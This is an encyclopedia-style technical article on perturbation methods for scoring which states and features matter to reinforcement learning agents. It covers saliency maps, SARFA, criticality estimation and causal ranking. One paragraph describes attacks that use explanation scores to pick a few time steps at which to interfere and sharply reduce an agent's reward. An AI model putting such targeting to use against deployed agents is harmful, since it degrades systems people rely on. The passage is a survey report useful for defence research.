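# Perturbation Analysis of State Importance in Reinforcement Learning Agents

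## What it means for a state to matter to an agent

Perturbation analysis of state importance is a family of methods for finding which moments in an AI agent's behaviour matter most. An analyst alters something at one moment, such as the image the agent receives or the action it takes, and measures how much an outcome changes. Researchers apply these methods mainly to agents trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Researchers also apply the methods to robots that imitate human demonstrations and to language models that use software tools.

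The methods rely on the fact that, in tasks with many steps, the agent's choice of action usually matters little, but at a few moments it matters a lot. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* with a self-driving car on a highway. With no other vehicle nearby, the car can speed up or slow down slightly, or edge to one side, without consequence. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once. Huang and colleagues call a moment like that a critical state.

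Robot arms show the same pattern. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang et al., 2026) scored every moment of a demonstration in which a gripper picks up a hammer and drives in a nail. The score peaked while the gripper was lining up with the handle, just before it touched anything. A small error there can make the hammer fall and ruin the attempt, but the arm can usually recover from an error made far from the handle.

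### The basic terms

An agent is a program that chooses an action in an environment at each time step. The state is the agent's situation at that time step. In the video game Pong, the state is the positions of the paddles and the ball. For a robot arm, it is the arm's joint angles and the objects around it. For a language model agent, it is the full context from which the model chooses its next action, including the instructions, earlier messages and tool results.

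The observation is the input that the agent's network receives at a state, and it can contain less information than the state. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) worked with an agent that moves through a small grid of rooms and receives only the view in front of it. When the agent faces a wall, it sees a few cells and the rest of the view is black, but after one turn it can see much of the room. The distinction between observation and state matters because an analyst can alter the observation without changing the state. For example, if an analyst erases the ball from a game frame before the agent receives it, the ball keeps moving in the game.

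A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each available action. In current agents it is usually a neural network. After each action, the environment gives the agent a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the task. Many systems discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step, so the return from a given step is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

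The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Comparing Q(s, a) across the actions at one state shows how much the choice there affects the return. An analyst can estimate Q(s, a) by putting the agent in state s, forcing action a, letting the policy choose every later action, and averaging the return over many such runs, called rollouts. Reading the value from a network that learned to predict Q during training takes almost no time, but any error in the network's prediction carries over into the importance score.

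Some tasks have no reward formula. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people judge pieces of behaviour, and developers train a model on those judgements to score states or behaviour. This learned reward function replaces a hand-written reward. Zhang and Kashima (2024), in *Learning State Importance for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite Christiano and colleagues (2017), who solved tasks that had no reward function while people labelled less than 1% of the agent's interactions. However, a preference usually covers a whole stretch of behaviour. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that current methods need a lot of data and produce poor reward models because they don't determine which parts of the behaviour led to the preference.

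### The common recipe

All the methods share one procedure. The analyst picks an outcome to watch, perturbs something at a state, measures the change in the outcome, does the same at other states and ranks the states by the size of the change. For a numerical outcome such as the return:

importance of s = average outcome of the unperturbed run − average outcome with the perturbation at s

Most of the disagreement in the field is about what to change in a state and which outcome to measure. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) replace the agent's actions with random ones over a chosen number of consecutive steps and measure the effect on return. Ciftci and colleagues train an adversary to find the most damaging action within a small distance of the intended one. Others skip the altered run and estimate the effect with a proxy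 that takes less computation. In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) use the variance of expected return across actions.

The averages in the formula need care, because an outcome can vary for reasons unrelated to the state being tested. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that withheld a tool a language model agent needed, so the agent had to wait until the tool became available. In every run of one group, the agent waited, refusing cleanly and making no tool call, yet the reward was 0 in some runs and 1 in others. The agent's behaviour at that point was the same in every run, so it could not explain the difference. An analyst who treated the spread of rewards as a sign of importance would have flagged the wrong step.

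### A corridor, a junction and a bridge

In a small example map, the agent starts in a corridor five cells long, where every action moves it one cell forward. The corridor ends at a junction with two exits, one to a bridge and the other to a detour with no further choices and a total reward of 6. On the bridge, the agent again has two actions. One reaches a goal with a reward of 10, and the other ends the episode with a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted. The agent has learned the best policy, so it crosses the bridge and receives 10.

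If one action is drawn uniformly at random and the policy chooses all the others, the average reward depends on where the random action occurs. In the corridor, the agent moves forward whatever the draw and still collects 10. At the junction, half of the draws lead to the bridge, which the policy crosses safely for 10, and half lead to the detour for 6, for an average of 8. On the bridge, the draw yields either 10 or 0, for an average of 5. At the goal, the reward is already certain.

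| Place | Steps spent there | Reward paid there | Average return after one random action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (any one of five cells) | 5 in all | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Junction | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Bridge | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Goal | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Simpler measures get this map wrong. Counting visits puts the corridor first, since the agent spends five of its eight steps there. Ranking places by reward puts the goal first, although by then the agent has nothing left to decide. The expected return is 10 at every cell along the way, so it cannot rank them.

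The same mismatch occurs in trained agents. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) includes a heat map for CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The pole spends most of its time near the centre, but the policy's decisions matter more when the pole is close to falling.

The losses in the table depend on the policy as much as on the map. Suppose another agent always takes the detour, although it would cross the bridge correctly if it got there. Its return is 6. A random action at the junction raises the average return to 8, so the loss is −2. The loss is negative because the policy makes a mistake at the junction. An analyst who scores only the states this agent visits will never test the bridge.

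The ranking also depends on how the replacement action is chosen. If the worst available action is used instead of a random one, the best policy loses 4 at the junction and 10 on the bridge, so the bridge still ranks first. But if the bridge has ten actions and only one is fatal, a random replacement there loses 1 on average, less than the 2 lost at the junction, while the worst action still loses 10. The junction then ranks first if the analyst is worried about random errors, and the bridge does if the worry is deliberate interference.

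### Four questions behind one word

Researchers use "importance" for the answers to at least four questions, and a state can come top on one and bottom on another.

One question is whether the policy's output depends on a given input. An analyst tests this by changing the observation and comparing the action probabilities before and after, without considering the return. A second question, which the table above answers, is whether the return depends on the decision made in that state. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the difference with a vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and the vehicle turns right, but the road to the left is just as short. The sign therefore influences which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels. They argue that earlier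 work often failed to distinguish the two questions clearly and produced misleading explanations as a result.

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a numerical example with a one-step task. The state consists of two numbers, S₁ and S₂, and the agent chooses an action a. All three lie between −1 and 1, and the reward is 100·S₂ + a·S₁. The best action depends only on S₁. It is −1 if S₁ is negative and 1 otherwise. But a method that perturbs each number and measures the change in the Q-value ranks S₂ first, because S₂ has the larger coefficient. The agent has no control over S₂, which adds the same amount to the reward for every action. The rewards for the best and worst actions differ by 2|S₁|, which is at most 2, whatever the value of S₂. A score based on Q-values can therefore fail to show what matters to the decision if it tracks how high the value is and ignores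 how the value differs between actions.

An analyst can test whether a learned reward function depends on a state by perturbing the reward model's input and measuring how its score changes. The agent need not be running. Suppose the people who compared clips of the corridor task preferred those in which the agent moved quickly at the start. The trained model might then award points for certain corridor cells. Those cells would matter to the learned reward even though no decision in them affects the true return. Beechey and colleagues similarly distinguish an outcome from a prediction of it. The vehicle in their example ignores the distances printed on the signs, but an outside observer can use them to predict how long the trip will take.

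A state's importance can also mean how much a learner needs it in its training data. This matters mainly in behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations. Copying badly does no harm in the corridor but loses everything on the bridge. Ciftci and colleagues gave more training weight to states that scored high on a return-based ranking. Success rose from 68% to 91% at stacking cubes but went from 26% to 25% at inserting a peg. They attribute the difference to where the original clone made its errors, because extra weight helps if those errors cluster at critical states but does little for a clone that is already accurate there. A learner may therefore gain little from more training on a state that matters greatly to the return.

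For language model agents, the choice of which state to train on can determine whether training helps or hurts. Chen and colleagues compared training on the model's response before a missing tool arrived with training on its response afterwards. Training on the later response raised benchmark accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, while training on the earlier one lowered it to 9.5%. In a companion task, where the user at first left out a detail the tool needed, training on the earlier response worked better, raising accuracy from 43.5% to 47.3%, compared with 44.5% for the later one. The gap in the second task is small, and the figure for the poorer choice in each task comes from a single training run, but the missing-tool result is too large to be explained by chance variation between its four runs.

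Luss and colleagues use another sense of importance, one not based on perturbation. They look for "strategic states", which an agent following the policy heads for on its way elsewhere, such as the doorways in a grid of four rooms. They find them by counting how many of the policy's likely routes pass through each state. In a small Pac-Man game, they compared these with the states where Q-values differ most between actions. The states with the largest differences included positions right beside a pill that carried a penalty, where the choice of action has large consequences but which the agent has no reason to aim for. Conversely, every route on the corridor map passes through the last corridor cell, but a random action there does no harm.

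### Whole states and the features inside them

A score for a whole state identifies a moment that matters to the agent, and scores for individual features identify what matters within that moment, such as a patch of pixels or the speed of a vehicle. The loss of 5 on the bridge shows that the decision there matters, but not whether the agent was responding to the planks or the handrail.

Beechey and colleagues assign importance to individual features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. They apply this to two versions of the vehicle at the junction. Version A turns right if the direction on the sign is visible, and version B turns right if either the direction or the distance is visible. Without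 that information, each version turns right with probability 0.5. Both versions always turn right when the whole sign is visible, but the direction gets all the credit in version A (0.5), while the direction and distance get 0.25 each in version B. The explanation depends on an assumption about what the agent would do with part of its input missing, which may never happen in normal operation.

In both versions the credits add up to 0.5, the difference between turning right with certainty and turning right with probability 0.5. The total would be the same if the left turn led off a cliff, because these scores divide up the agent's decision without measuring how much the choice affects the outcome. To measure that, Beechey and colleagues define a separate set of Shapley values for outcomes.

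### What people use the scores for

The most obvious use of criticality scores is debugging. An episode can run to thousands or millions of steps, and Grushin and colleagues propose using the scores to direct an analyst to the few decisions that most affected the result. For live supervision, they use the scores to derive a safety margin, which is the number of random actions an agent can take before the loss is likely to exceed a chosen tolerance. For one agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, 47% of its losses fell within the smallest 5% of safety margins. A supervisor who watched only those decisions could have been watching at nearly half of the losses, but the percentage doesn't measure how many a person could have prevented.

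Huang and colleagues show people a policy's critical states before they rely on it. A passenger who learns that a car's policy rates stopping at an empty crosswalk as critical has a reason to decline the ride. In a first experiment, 72 participants saw either hand-picked states from Pong or only a success rate. Trust fell sharply when an example showed the policy taking a wrong action. Missing or superfluous examples did not significantly change trust ratings. Almost half of those who had seen only correct examples still chose to take over at a critical moment the policy could handle, so the examples helped people spot a bad policy more than they reassured them about a good one. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) applies the idea to reward models and selects its examples partly by how critical the starting state is.

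Ciftci and colleagues raised average success across four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 61.5% by weighting training demonstrations with their importance scores. Training on a quarter of the states, chosen by score, gave 54%, better than uniform training on the full set. On a physical arm, success at hanging a roll of tape on a hook rose from 56% to 88%, though with only 25 attempts per policy. Even a reasonable-sounding definition of importance can hurt training. Weighting states by how close the gripper was to the object cut average success in simulation to 2%.

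Attackers can also use importance scores. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes attacks that use an explanation method to help select 10% of an agent's time steps, and that substantially reduce its reward by interfering with only those steps. The attacks work better when the explanation is more faithful.

### Where the methods sit among explanation methods

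Cheng and colleagues sort the field by whether credit goes to features of the observation, states along a trajectory, items in the training data, or the model itself, as with policies in the form of readable decision trees. Perturbation appears at the first three levels. For features, researchers alter parts of Atari game frames and observe the policy. For states, a method called StateMask trains a second network to substitute random actions where this harms the final reward least, and treats the remaining steps as critical. For data, researchers hide parts of a training set and observe the effect on a language model. These three levels correspond fairly well to the questions about the policy's input, the return and the learner's data, but learned reward functions have no level of their own.

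*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers up to 2024 and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. This splits perturbation methods across categories. Ten works that perturb images to produce saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels behind a decision) come under single actions, while eight works on critical states come under whole policies, as ways to summarise them. Sequences have the fewest works, 13 in all, and only four try to pick out the important elements of a given sequence.

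Researchers usually test such methods by perturbation. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, they disturb or remove whatever an explanation ranks highest and check that performance drops. Zhang and Kashima likewise use a perturbation analysis to evaluate the state importance that their system learns. Direct comparisons between methods are much less common, appearing in only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within the field.

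## Perturbing the observation and watching the policy's output

The oldest form of perturbation analysis works on a single observation. An analyst runs the agent's network on a game frame, alters a small patch of the frame, runs the network again and scores how much the output changed. Repeating this for patches all over the frame produces a saliency map. The game does not advance during the analysis, so the method needs no rollouts. It works on any agent whose inputs and outputs the analyst can access.

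Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, adapted the method to agents that play Atari games. Earlier work on image classifiers had covered patches with a grey square, but a square adds edges and a colour of its own, which can change the output by themselves. Greydanus and colleagues blurred the patch instead. Let I be the frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a soft spot centred on pixel (i, j) that fades from 1 to 0. Multiplying pixel by pixel, the perturbed frame is

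I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Blurring the ball in Pong leaves it on the screen but makes its position less certain. The score for that location is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π is the list of raw numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities in its last step. The score is therefore half the sum of the squared changes. A second map does the same for the network's estimate of future reward. Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction, which on an 80-by-80 frame comes to 256 extra runs of the network.

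The researchers tested the method on agents whose habits they knew in advance. One set of agents learned to copy an expert player from frames in which a few pixels at the top indicated the expert's most likely action. A control set saw random values in those pixels. Both sets scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the first set by highlighting the hint pixels. Among 31 students who compared two such agents, the share who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

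The maps also helped with debugging. Several weak Ms. Pac-Man agents showed no response to the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the game gave a reward of zero when a ghost caught the agent.

### Isolating the chosen action

The squared-distance score adds up changes across all actions, which can mislead an analyst who wants to know why the agent chose one of them. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every white move, so earlier methods mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn whose removal improves a different move but leaves the chosen move as good as before.

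Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. For the chosen action â, the share is

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The drop in this share after the perturbation, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â), is zero if every Q-value changes by the same amount. SARFA then computes shares among only the remaining actions and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to measure how much the perturbation changes them. K = 1/(1 + D) equals 1 when these shares stay the same and falls towards 0 as they change more. The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

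Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values 2, 1 and 0, and picks the first. Applying both scores to the Q-values gives:

| Effect of the perturbation | New Q-values | Squared-distance score | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fall by 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action falls by 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| A rival action rises by 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The top row corresponds to the white queen. The squared-distance score ranks it first although the agent's preferences between actions are unchanged, and SARFA removes it completely. The bottom row is closer to the pawn. Its correction is slight because K is still 0.94, so a modest change to a rival action can still give a feature a fairly high SARFA score.

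Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles each. The players solved 72.4% with SARFA maps, 56.7% with no map and 40.8% with maps made by the Greydanus method, which often highlighted pieces unrelated to the tactic. The SARFA maps evidently help people find a good move. The result is weaker evidence about how Stockfish found that move, since a map could match players' intuitions without matching the engine's calculation. SARFA also works by removing pieces, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered.

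### From a map to a score for the state

A saliency map ranks locations within a frame. To rank the frames themselves, an analyst can define the importance of state s as the sum of S(i, j) over all locations. A frame then scores higher when many small blurs each change the output a lot.

Greydanus and colleagues produced this kind of time series more directly. Their agents carried a memory from frame to frame, and the researchers shrank it by 1% at each step and recorded the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect peaked just before the ball met the paddle. The researchers warned that the policy might be sensitive to any perturbation at that moment. That would be a problem for someone studying memory, but a score for the whole state is meant to capture general sensitivity.

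The sum misses effects that depend on combinations of features. In version B of the road-sign example, hiding only the direction or only the distance changes nothing, so both features and the state score zero, even though the vehicle would have to guess if both were hidden. The Shapley values in that example avoid this problem by also testing what happens when both are hidden.

Large objects also distort the total. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) added up the saliency over each object in a frame to get its percentage of the agent's attention. They first set every pixel with below-average saliency to zero, because the many faint values in a wide background such as the sky would otherwise add up to a high percentage. Comparing sums between frames requires raw scores. Many programs rescale each map from 0 to 1 for display, which erases the difference between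 a frame where the output moved a lot and one where it hardly moved.

The most serious gap is that the total does not measure how much the choice of action affects the return. On the bridge from the earlier example, a well-trained agent may favour the safe action so strongly that no single blur changes its output much. The bridge then gets a low total even though it has the most at stake. In the corridor, all actions lead to the same place, so training does nothing to keep the output steady, and the total could be high.

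### Testing the maps against the network

User studies can reward a map for looking convincing. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, therefore ran computational tests on five methods, using 1,000 states from each of four games. The agents were deep Q-networks, which output a Q-value for each action. Besides SARFA and the Greydanus method, which they call Noise Sensitivity, they tested three methods from image classification:

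- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small patch of one colour across the frame.
- RISE covers the frame with many random masks and averages the results.
- LIME splits the frame into segments, deletes random combinations of them and fits a simple model to the agent's outputs.

The first test, parameter randomisation, replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. Noise Sensitivity failed at the output layer, where its maps changed little. Swapping the blur for black circles did not help, but scoring only the chosen action largely fixed the problem. This supports Puri and colleagues' objection to adding up all actions. LIME's maps stayed similar on one of three measures, which compares edges. Huber and colleagues attribute this to LIME using the same segments before and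 after randomisation, so the borders between segments stay in place.

The second test, called insertion, starts with the whole frame hidden and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's output should recover early, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues tried hiding the frame with black pixels and with random pixel values. They scored the value of the state by dividing the chosen action's Q-value by its original value, and the choice of action by the advantage, which is the chosen action's Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions.

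The table gives the best of the five methods in each test, with the score of a randomly generated map in brackets.

| Game | State value, black fill | Advantage, black fill | State value, random fill | Advantage, random fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
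| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Noise 0.38 (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

SARFA best explained the choice of action under black fill in three games, but it did poorly on state value. Consistent with this, none of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the on-screen score, which is a good guide to how well the game is going, while the other methods regularly highlighted it. Under random fill, a random map beat all five methods on advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

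Much of this depends on the fill. The versions of Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA in the table used black patches to build their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched Occlusion Sensitivity to grey, its state-value score for Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 under random fill but fell from 3.08 to 0.32 under black fill, below the random map. SARFA showed a similar reversal when they replaced its black circles with blur. A good insertion score can therefore come partly from using similar perturbations to build the map and to test it. Huber and colleagues had also tuned every method on this test, trying 4,918 combinations of settings, but no method did well on all four versions. Scores also varied widely between states, with standard deviations often as large as the averages.

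Researchers in medical imaging have run into the same difficulty. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the size of the perturbed patches, the replacement values and the choice of output among the decisions that can affect the results of such tests.

### Training a network to draw the map

More recent work trains a second network to produce the map. One such system, VisionMask (Zuo et al., IJCAI 2025), outputs a mask for each available action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is low, background replaces the original frame. The agent stays fixed while VisionMask learns to satisfy three conditions. The pixels kept by the chosen action's mask should lead the agent to that action, and those kept by other masks should lead it away. The pixels left out should not favor any action. The mask should cover only a small part of the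 frame.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods on six tasks, including Super Mario Bros. and a highway-driving simulator. They measured how often the agent picked its original action when it received only the masked frame. VisionMask scored between 87.8% and 99.6%. On Super Mario Bros. it scored 95.9%, while SARFA and the Greydanus method both scored 16.9%. The gap was much smaller on the highway task, where VisionMask scored 98.1% and SARFA 97.6%. VisionMask also had the best insertion score on all six tasks. The deletion test reverses insertion by removing the top-ranked pixels first. VisionMask had the best deletion score on every task except Super Mario Bros., where RISE beat it.

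These margins arise partly because VisionMask is trained to keep the agent's action unchanged under the mask, which is also one of the tests used to evaluate it. The older methods score patches one at a time and do not search for a set of pixels sufficient for the action. The choice of fill also affects the scores. On Super Mario Bros., VisionMask's insertion score was 67.5% with background fill and 51.7% with black, although black gave the better deletion score.

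In a study with 63 participants, more than 89% found VisionMask's maps helpful, but the participants did not rate any other method's maps for comparison. Summing each mask's values is also a poor way to rank states by importance. Training pulls the average value of each mask towards a fixed target, so the sums should be similar whether or not the state matters.

### Testing what people conclude from the maps

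Researchers can draw a wrong explanation from even an accurate saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty were explanations of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

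Atrey and colleagues proposed stating such claims in a fixed form: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. An analyst can test the claim by changing the object in the game and checking whether the saliency and behaviour change accordingly. They used Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's internal state. The game draws the new frame from the edited state, so the agent sees a picture consistent with the game's rules, whereas a blurred frame may be unlike anything it saw in training.

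Their first case was Breakout, where strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But it faded when the researchers shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. The pattern also changed when they reflected the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

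In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, so the display influenced its play. But the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original in every case, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward, between 0.04 and 0.27. The saliency map identified an input the agent used but gave little indication of how much performance depended on it.

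They also tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations no larger than 0.063 in either direction.

These results led Atrey and colleagues to call saliency maps exploratory, meaning that they can suggest what to test but cannot establish an explanation. The experiments do not show that the maps were wrong. In the Breakout case, a map that changes with the tunnel's position may accurately reflect a policy that depends on position, in which case people misread the map. Huber and colleagues similarly note that when a hypothesis fails, either the map or the observer could be at fault. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps on such agents as mainly exploratory.

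### Letting a change spread to other features

When Atrey and colleagues moved an object in Toybox, the game updated everything that depended on it. Most observation perturbations change one input and hold the rest fixed, which can produce an impossible state. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* offers a remedy for agents whose input is a short list of numbers, such as speed and distance. The analyst supplies a diagram of which features affect which others, and then fits a function for each link using recorded runs. To score a feature, the method works out the chance influences present in the current state, raises the feature by a small amount δ, recalculates every feature that depends on it, and finds the new action. The importance is

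w = |new action − old action| / δ

In practice the method repeats this with a decrease of δ and averages the two results.

In one test, a car has to stop at a wall, and its policy decides when to brake using only the distance remaining. An ordinary perturbation therefore gives the distance already travelled a score of zero. In the causal version, moving the car forward also shortens the distance remaining, so both features get the same score, which peaks at 0.502 around the moment the car starts to brake. The ordinary score is correct for finding which inputs the policy reads, and the causal score for finding what the car would have done had it been further along the road.

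The same approach extends across time. The analyst links copies of the diagram in sequence, one per time step, and follows a change at an early step through to a later action. In the paper's Blackjack example, changing the player's hand at any earlier step had about the same effect on the fourth action, since an extra point stays in the hand. Earlier actions had more effect the closer they were to the fourth.

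Blackjack also showed a weakness in scoring features by the change in action alone. Adding one point to the hand usually didn't change the choice between drawing and sticking, so the hand got an importance score of zero at most steps, even though the policy depends on it. Scoring by the change in Q-value gave more sensible results here, although, as described earlier, it can favour features that don't affect the choice.

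The size of the perturbation affects all these scores. In one worked example, a feature S₁ influences the action both directly and through a second feature, S₂, whose effect is squared. With the paper's constants, raising S₁ by δ gives a causal score of 5.88 + 8δ, which is 6.68 for δ = 0.1 and 13.88 for δ = 1. An ordinary perturbation, which ignores the route through S₂, gives 1 in both cases.

For the car, a larger δ gave more time steps a score above zero, because it could push the car past the braking point from further away. It also lowered the highest score. The car always accelerates or brakes at full strength, so the change in action has a fixed size while the δ that divides it grows. A very small δ may not change the action at all, making an important feature look irrelevant. The paper concludes that scores computed with different values of δ are not comparable, and suggests dividing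 each set by its highest score to bring them closer to a common scale. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the overall pattern of importance persisted across several values of δ.

The method depends on a correct diagram, and errors in the fitted functions carry over into the scores. It is also hard to apply to images, where thousands of pixels interact and nobody can easily draw the links between them.

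## Replacing the action at one step and re-running the episode

An analyst can measure a state's importance by changing the agent's action there and simulating the rest of the episode. The simulation takes more computation than blurring a frame, but the score is in units of return.

Grushin and colleagues call the resulting loss true criticality. For a policy π, a time step t and a number of steps n, it is

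c(t, n) = E[R | π] − E[R | π′(t, n)]

where R is the discounted return from step t onward. The perturbed policy π′(t, n) picks actions uniformly at random for n steps in a row, starting at t, and follows π the rest of the time.

With n = 1, the formula gives the corridor example's losses of 0 in the corridor, 2 at the junction and 5 on the bridge. If the agent instead takes two random actions from the junction, the first leads half the time to the detour and a reward of 6, and half the time to the bridge, where the second yields 5 on average. The average return is 5.5, so the loss is 4.5. This is less than the sum of the separate junction and bridge losses because the agent reaches the bridge only half the time.

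### Estimating the loss in a simulator

An exact calculation would have to cover every sequence of random actions. An agent with six actions has about 2.8 trillion possible sequences of 16 steps, so Grushin and colleagues take a sample:

1. Run the episode under the policy up to step t and save the simulator's state.
2. Continue under the policy for h more steps and record the discounted return.
3. Reload the saved state, take n random actions, hand control back to the policy until h steps have passed, and record the return. Repeat this N times with new random draws.
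4. Subtract the average perturbed return from the unperturbed return.

Stopping after h steps causes what Grushin and colleagues call horizon error, the share of the loss that falls after the cut-off. If the expected loss of reward is the same at every step, this share is γʰ, where γ is the discount factor. Limiting the error to ε therefore requires log ε / log γ steps, rounded up. With γ = 0.99, a 5% error requires 299 steps, and the 1% error they chose requires 459.

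Real losses are rarely so steady. Suppose the only effect of a wrong turn is that the agent misses a reward of 10 due 400 steps later. The discounted loss is 0.18, but a run of 299 steps gives an estimate of zero. The absolute error is small because discounting has already shrunk the reward, but an analyst who cares about undiscounted points would miss a loss of 10.

Sampling error comes from averaging a limited number of trials, N. At 95% confidence, it is at most about 1.96 × σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss across trials. If σ is 1 and the target error is 0.2, N has to be about 97. Grushin and colleagues recalculate the error after every trial and stop once it reaches the target, with a minimum of 10 trials.

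N grows with the square of σ, so the states with the most at stake tend to need the most trials. On the bridge, where σ is 5, the same target takes about 2,400 trials, compared with about 385 at the junction and the minimum of 10 in the corridor. The stopping rule can also fail when catastrophic actions are rare. If the bridge had ten actions and only one were fatal, ten trials would all miss the fatal one 35% of the time. Every trial would then give the same return, so the estimated error would be zero and the procedure would stop with a score of 0.

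The method needs a simulator that the analyst can reset. If the simulator can't save its state mid-episode but is deterministic, the analyst can replay the recorded actions from the start, which takes longer. The method does not work if the simulator is not deterministic and can't save its state. If the environment has random events, the analyst should also average the unperturbed return over N runs.

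Randomness in the agent can also skew the estimates. Grushin and colleagues ran the unperturbed episode only once because the games were deterministic, but one of the agents they tested had noise in its action values. If that single run goes unusually well or badly, it shifts the whole estimate for that state, and extra perturbed trials do not correct it. Their measurements for two games and two types of agent took about a week on a desktop computer, so the method suits analysis after the fact better than live supervision.

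### Ranking decisions by causal effect

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, arrive at nearly the same quantity from a philosophical account of causation, in which event A causes event B if A came first and B would not have happened without it. Here A is the agent's decision at one step and B is the agent's success in collecting the reward. A decision's causal effect is the expected return with the chosen action minus the expected return with a random one, with the policy choosing the actions at all other steps.

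The causal effect uses the return discounted from the start of the episode, whereas true criticality uses the return discounted from the perturbed step. In a deterministic episode, the causal effect at step t is therefore γᵗ times the one-step true criticality. With a discount factor of 0.99, a decision at step 100 gets only 37% of the score of a decision at the start with the same one-step true criticality. Without discounting, the two measures rank decisions in the same order.

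McNamee and Chockler tested their causal ranking in 20 small grid worlds where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. They kept the policy's actions in the top-ranked states and used random actions in the rest. As they kept more states, performance rose towards that of the full policy about as fast as it did with an earlier ranking that perturbs many steps per run. The causal ranking's scores are easier to interpret, since each one estimates a loss of return. However, the ranking treats decisions one at a time, so it can miss decisions that matter only in combination.

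### Choosing the replacement action

In Grushin and colleagues' definition, the random draw includes the action the policy would have taken anyway, so with |A| actions, one draw in |A| on average changes nothing. An analyst can instead exclude the policy's own action, which multiplies the one-step loss by |A|/(|A| − 1). In the example map, this doubles the losses to 4 at the junction and 10 on the bridge. With 18 actions, the loss rises by only 6%.

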